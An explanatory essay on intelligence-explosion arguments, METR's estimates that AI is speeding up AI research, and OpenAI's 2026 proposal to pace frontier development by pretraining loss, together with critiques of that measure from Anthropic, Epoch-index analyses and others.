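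Scott Alexander argues that an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to be real only in the loose sense that strength is. He compares it to a "strength explosion", in which the strongest members of a gym build better exercise machines, use them to get stronger, and can then build even better ones. After a few rounds they would easily beat their former selves at lifting, wrestling and gripping, and people could see this without a unit of strength. But if the machines trained only legs, the members would still lose arm-wrestling matches, and "strength explosion" would be a misleading name.

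The idea that AI research ability alone is enough requires only that AI can improve AI, not that abilities improve together at the start. Suppose each improvement halves the computing needed to train a model to a given standard, and the first takes 12 months. If each improvement makes AI so much better at research that the next takes half as long, they take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 24 months. If each takes 90% as long as the one before, the limit is 120 months. If later improvements are harder to find, and this cancels out the extra research ability, each takes 12 months and there is no explosion.

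This calculation uses only computing and time, both of which have units. In practice, an intelligence explosion would stop at some physical limit, or when experiments could go no faster. Whether one starts depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find compared with how quickly AI gets better at finding them. Comparing those two rates doesn't require a scale that ranks squirrels and people.

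Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that is better at nearly everything. In the five-task example, AI overtakes people at research in 2028. If progress on the remaining tasks then becomes three times as fast, AI overtakes people at engineering after four months instead of a year, at persuasion after one year instead of three, and at political strategy after just under three years instead of eight. This moves the "all tasks" date from 2036 to late 2030.

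That assumes AI research helps equally with every task. A company can test a new training method in days, but it may have to wait years to learn whether a political strategy worked. If progress in political strategy depends mostly on waiting for results, the forecast date for superhuman political strategy could stay near 2036 while everything else speeds up. The evidence that AI research ability could speed up AI research is better than the evidence that it would soon produce a superhuman politician.

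An intelligence explosion doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, but some of the evidence that one may be starting relies on such a scale. METR's study of Anthropic used the company's internal index, which combines many tests into one score. According to the Chinese publication 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), METR estimated that the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 times, which would be hard to distinguish from no change, to 2.9 times, which would be dramatic.

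METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and stressed how uncertain this was. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. METR's report was the biggest reason they brought their forecasts forward, so those forecasts depend partly on whether a point on Anthropic's index means the same at 130 as at 170.

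### A number that does track progress

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure. Language models begin their training by predicting text one small piece at a time, a stage called pretraining. Their average error on text they haven't seen is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of pieces of text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

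In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other methods in AI draw on the intelligence that comes from this simple process. He suggests that companies use loss, along with other measurements, to agree how far to go before they can better understand and monitor their models.

The loss figures follow progress to some extent. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

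Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

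Loss has a real zero, which the Epoch index lacks, and models can't get a perfect score on it as they can on an exam. But equal drops in loss may not bring equal gains in ability. Some text is unpredictable, so the lowest possible loss is above 0, and nobody knows by how much. If the minimum is 0.5, a drop from 0.76 to 0.68 removes 31% of the avoidable loss, but if the minimum is 0.2, the same drop removes only 14%.

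Loss also doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the sudden acceleration could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

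A bigger problem is that loss leaves out everything models learn after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward models for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. OpenAI's loss figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so they didn't reflect most of the company's progress in those years.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but objects to using it alone as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports his main example in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss than its o3 model, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing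 the more capable o3.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress is not reflected in loss. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as the record score for downloadable models (likely range 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading companies' models, a freeze on loss would only about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not, especially if a freeze led companies to put more effort into the later stages of training.

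Those later stages might even be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, one of the AI Futures Project's milestones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that companies could already build one without any further improvement in loss. They also show how a company could cheat on a limit on loss. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

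Loss is also a poor way to compare AI with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even a small version of GPT-3 at predicting the next piece of a text, so on this measure AI was already superhuman before ChatGPT came out.
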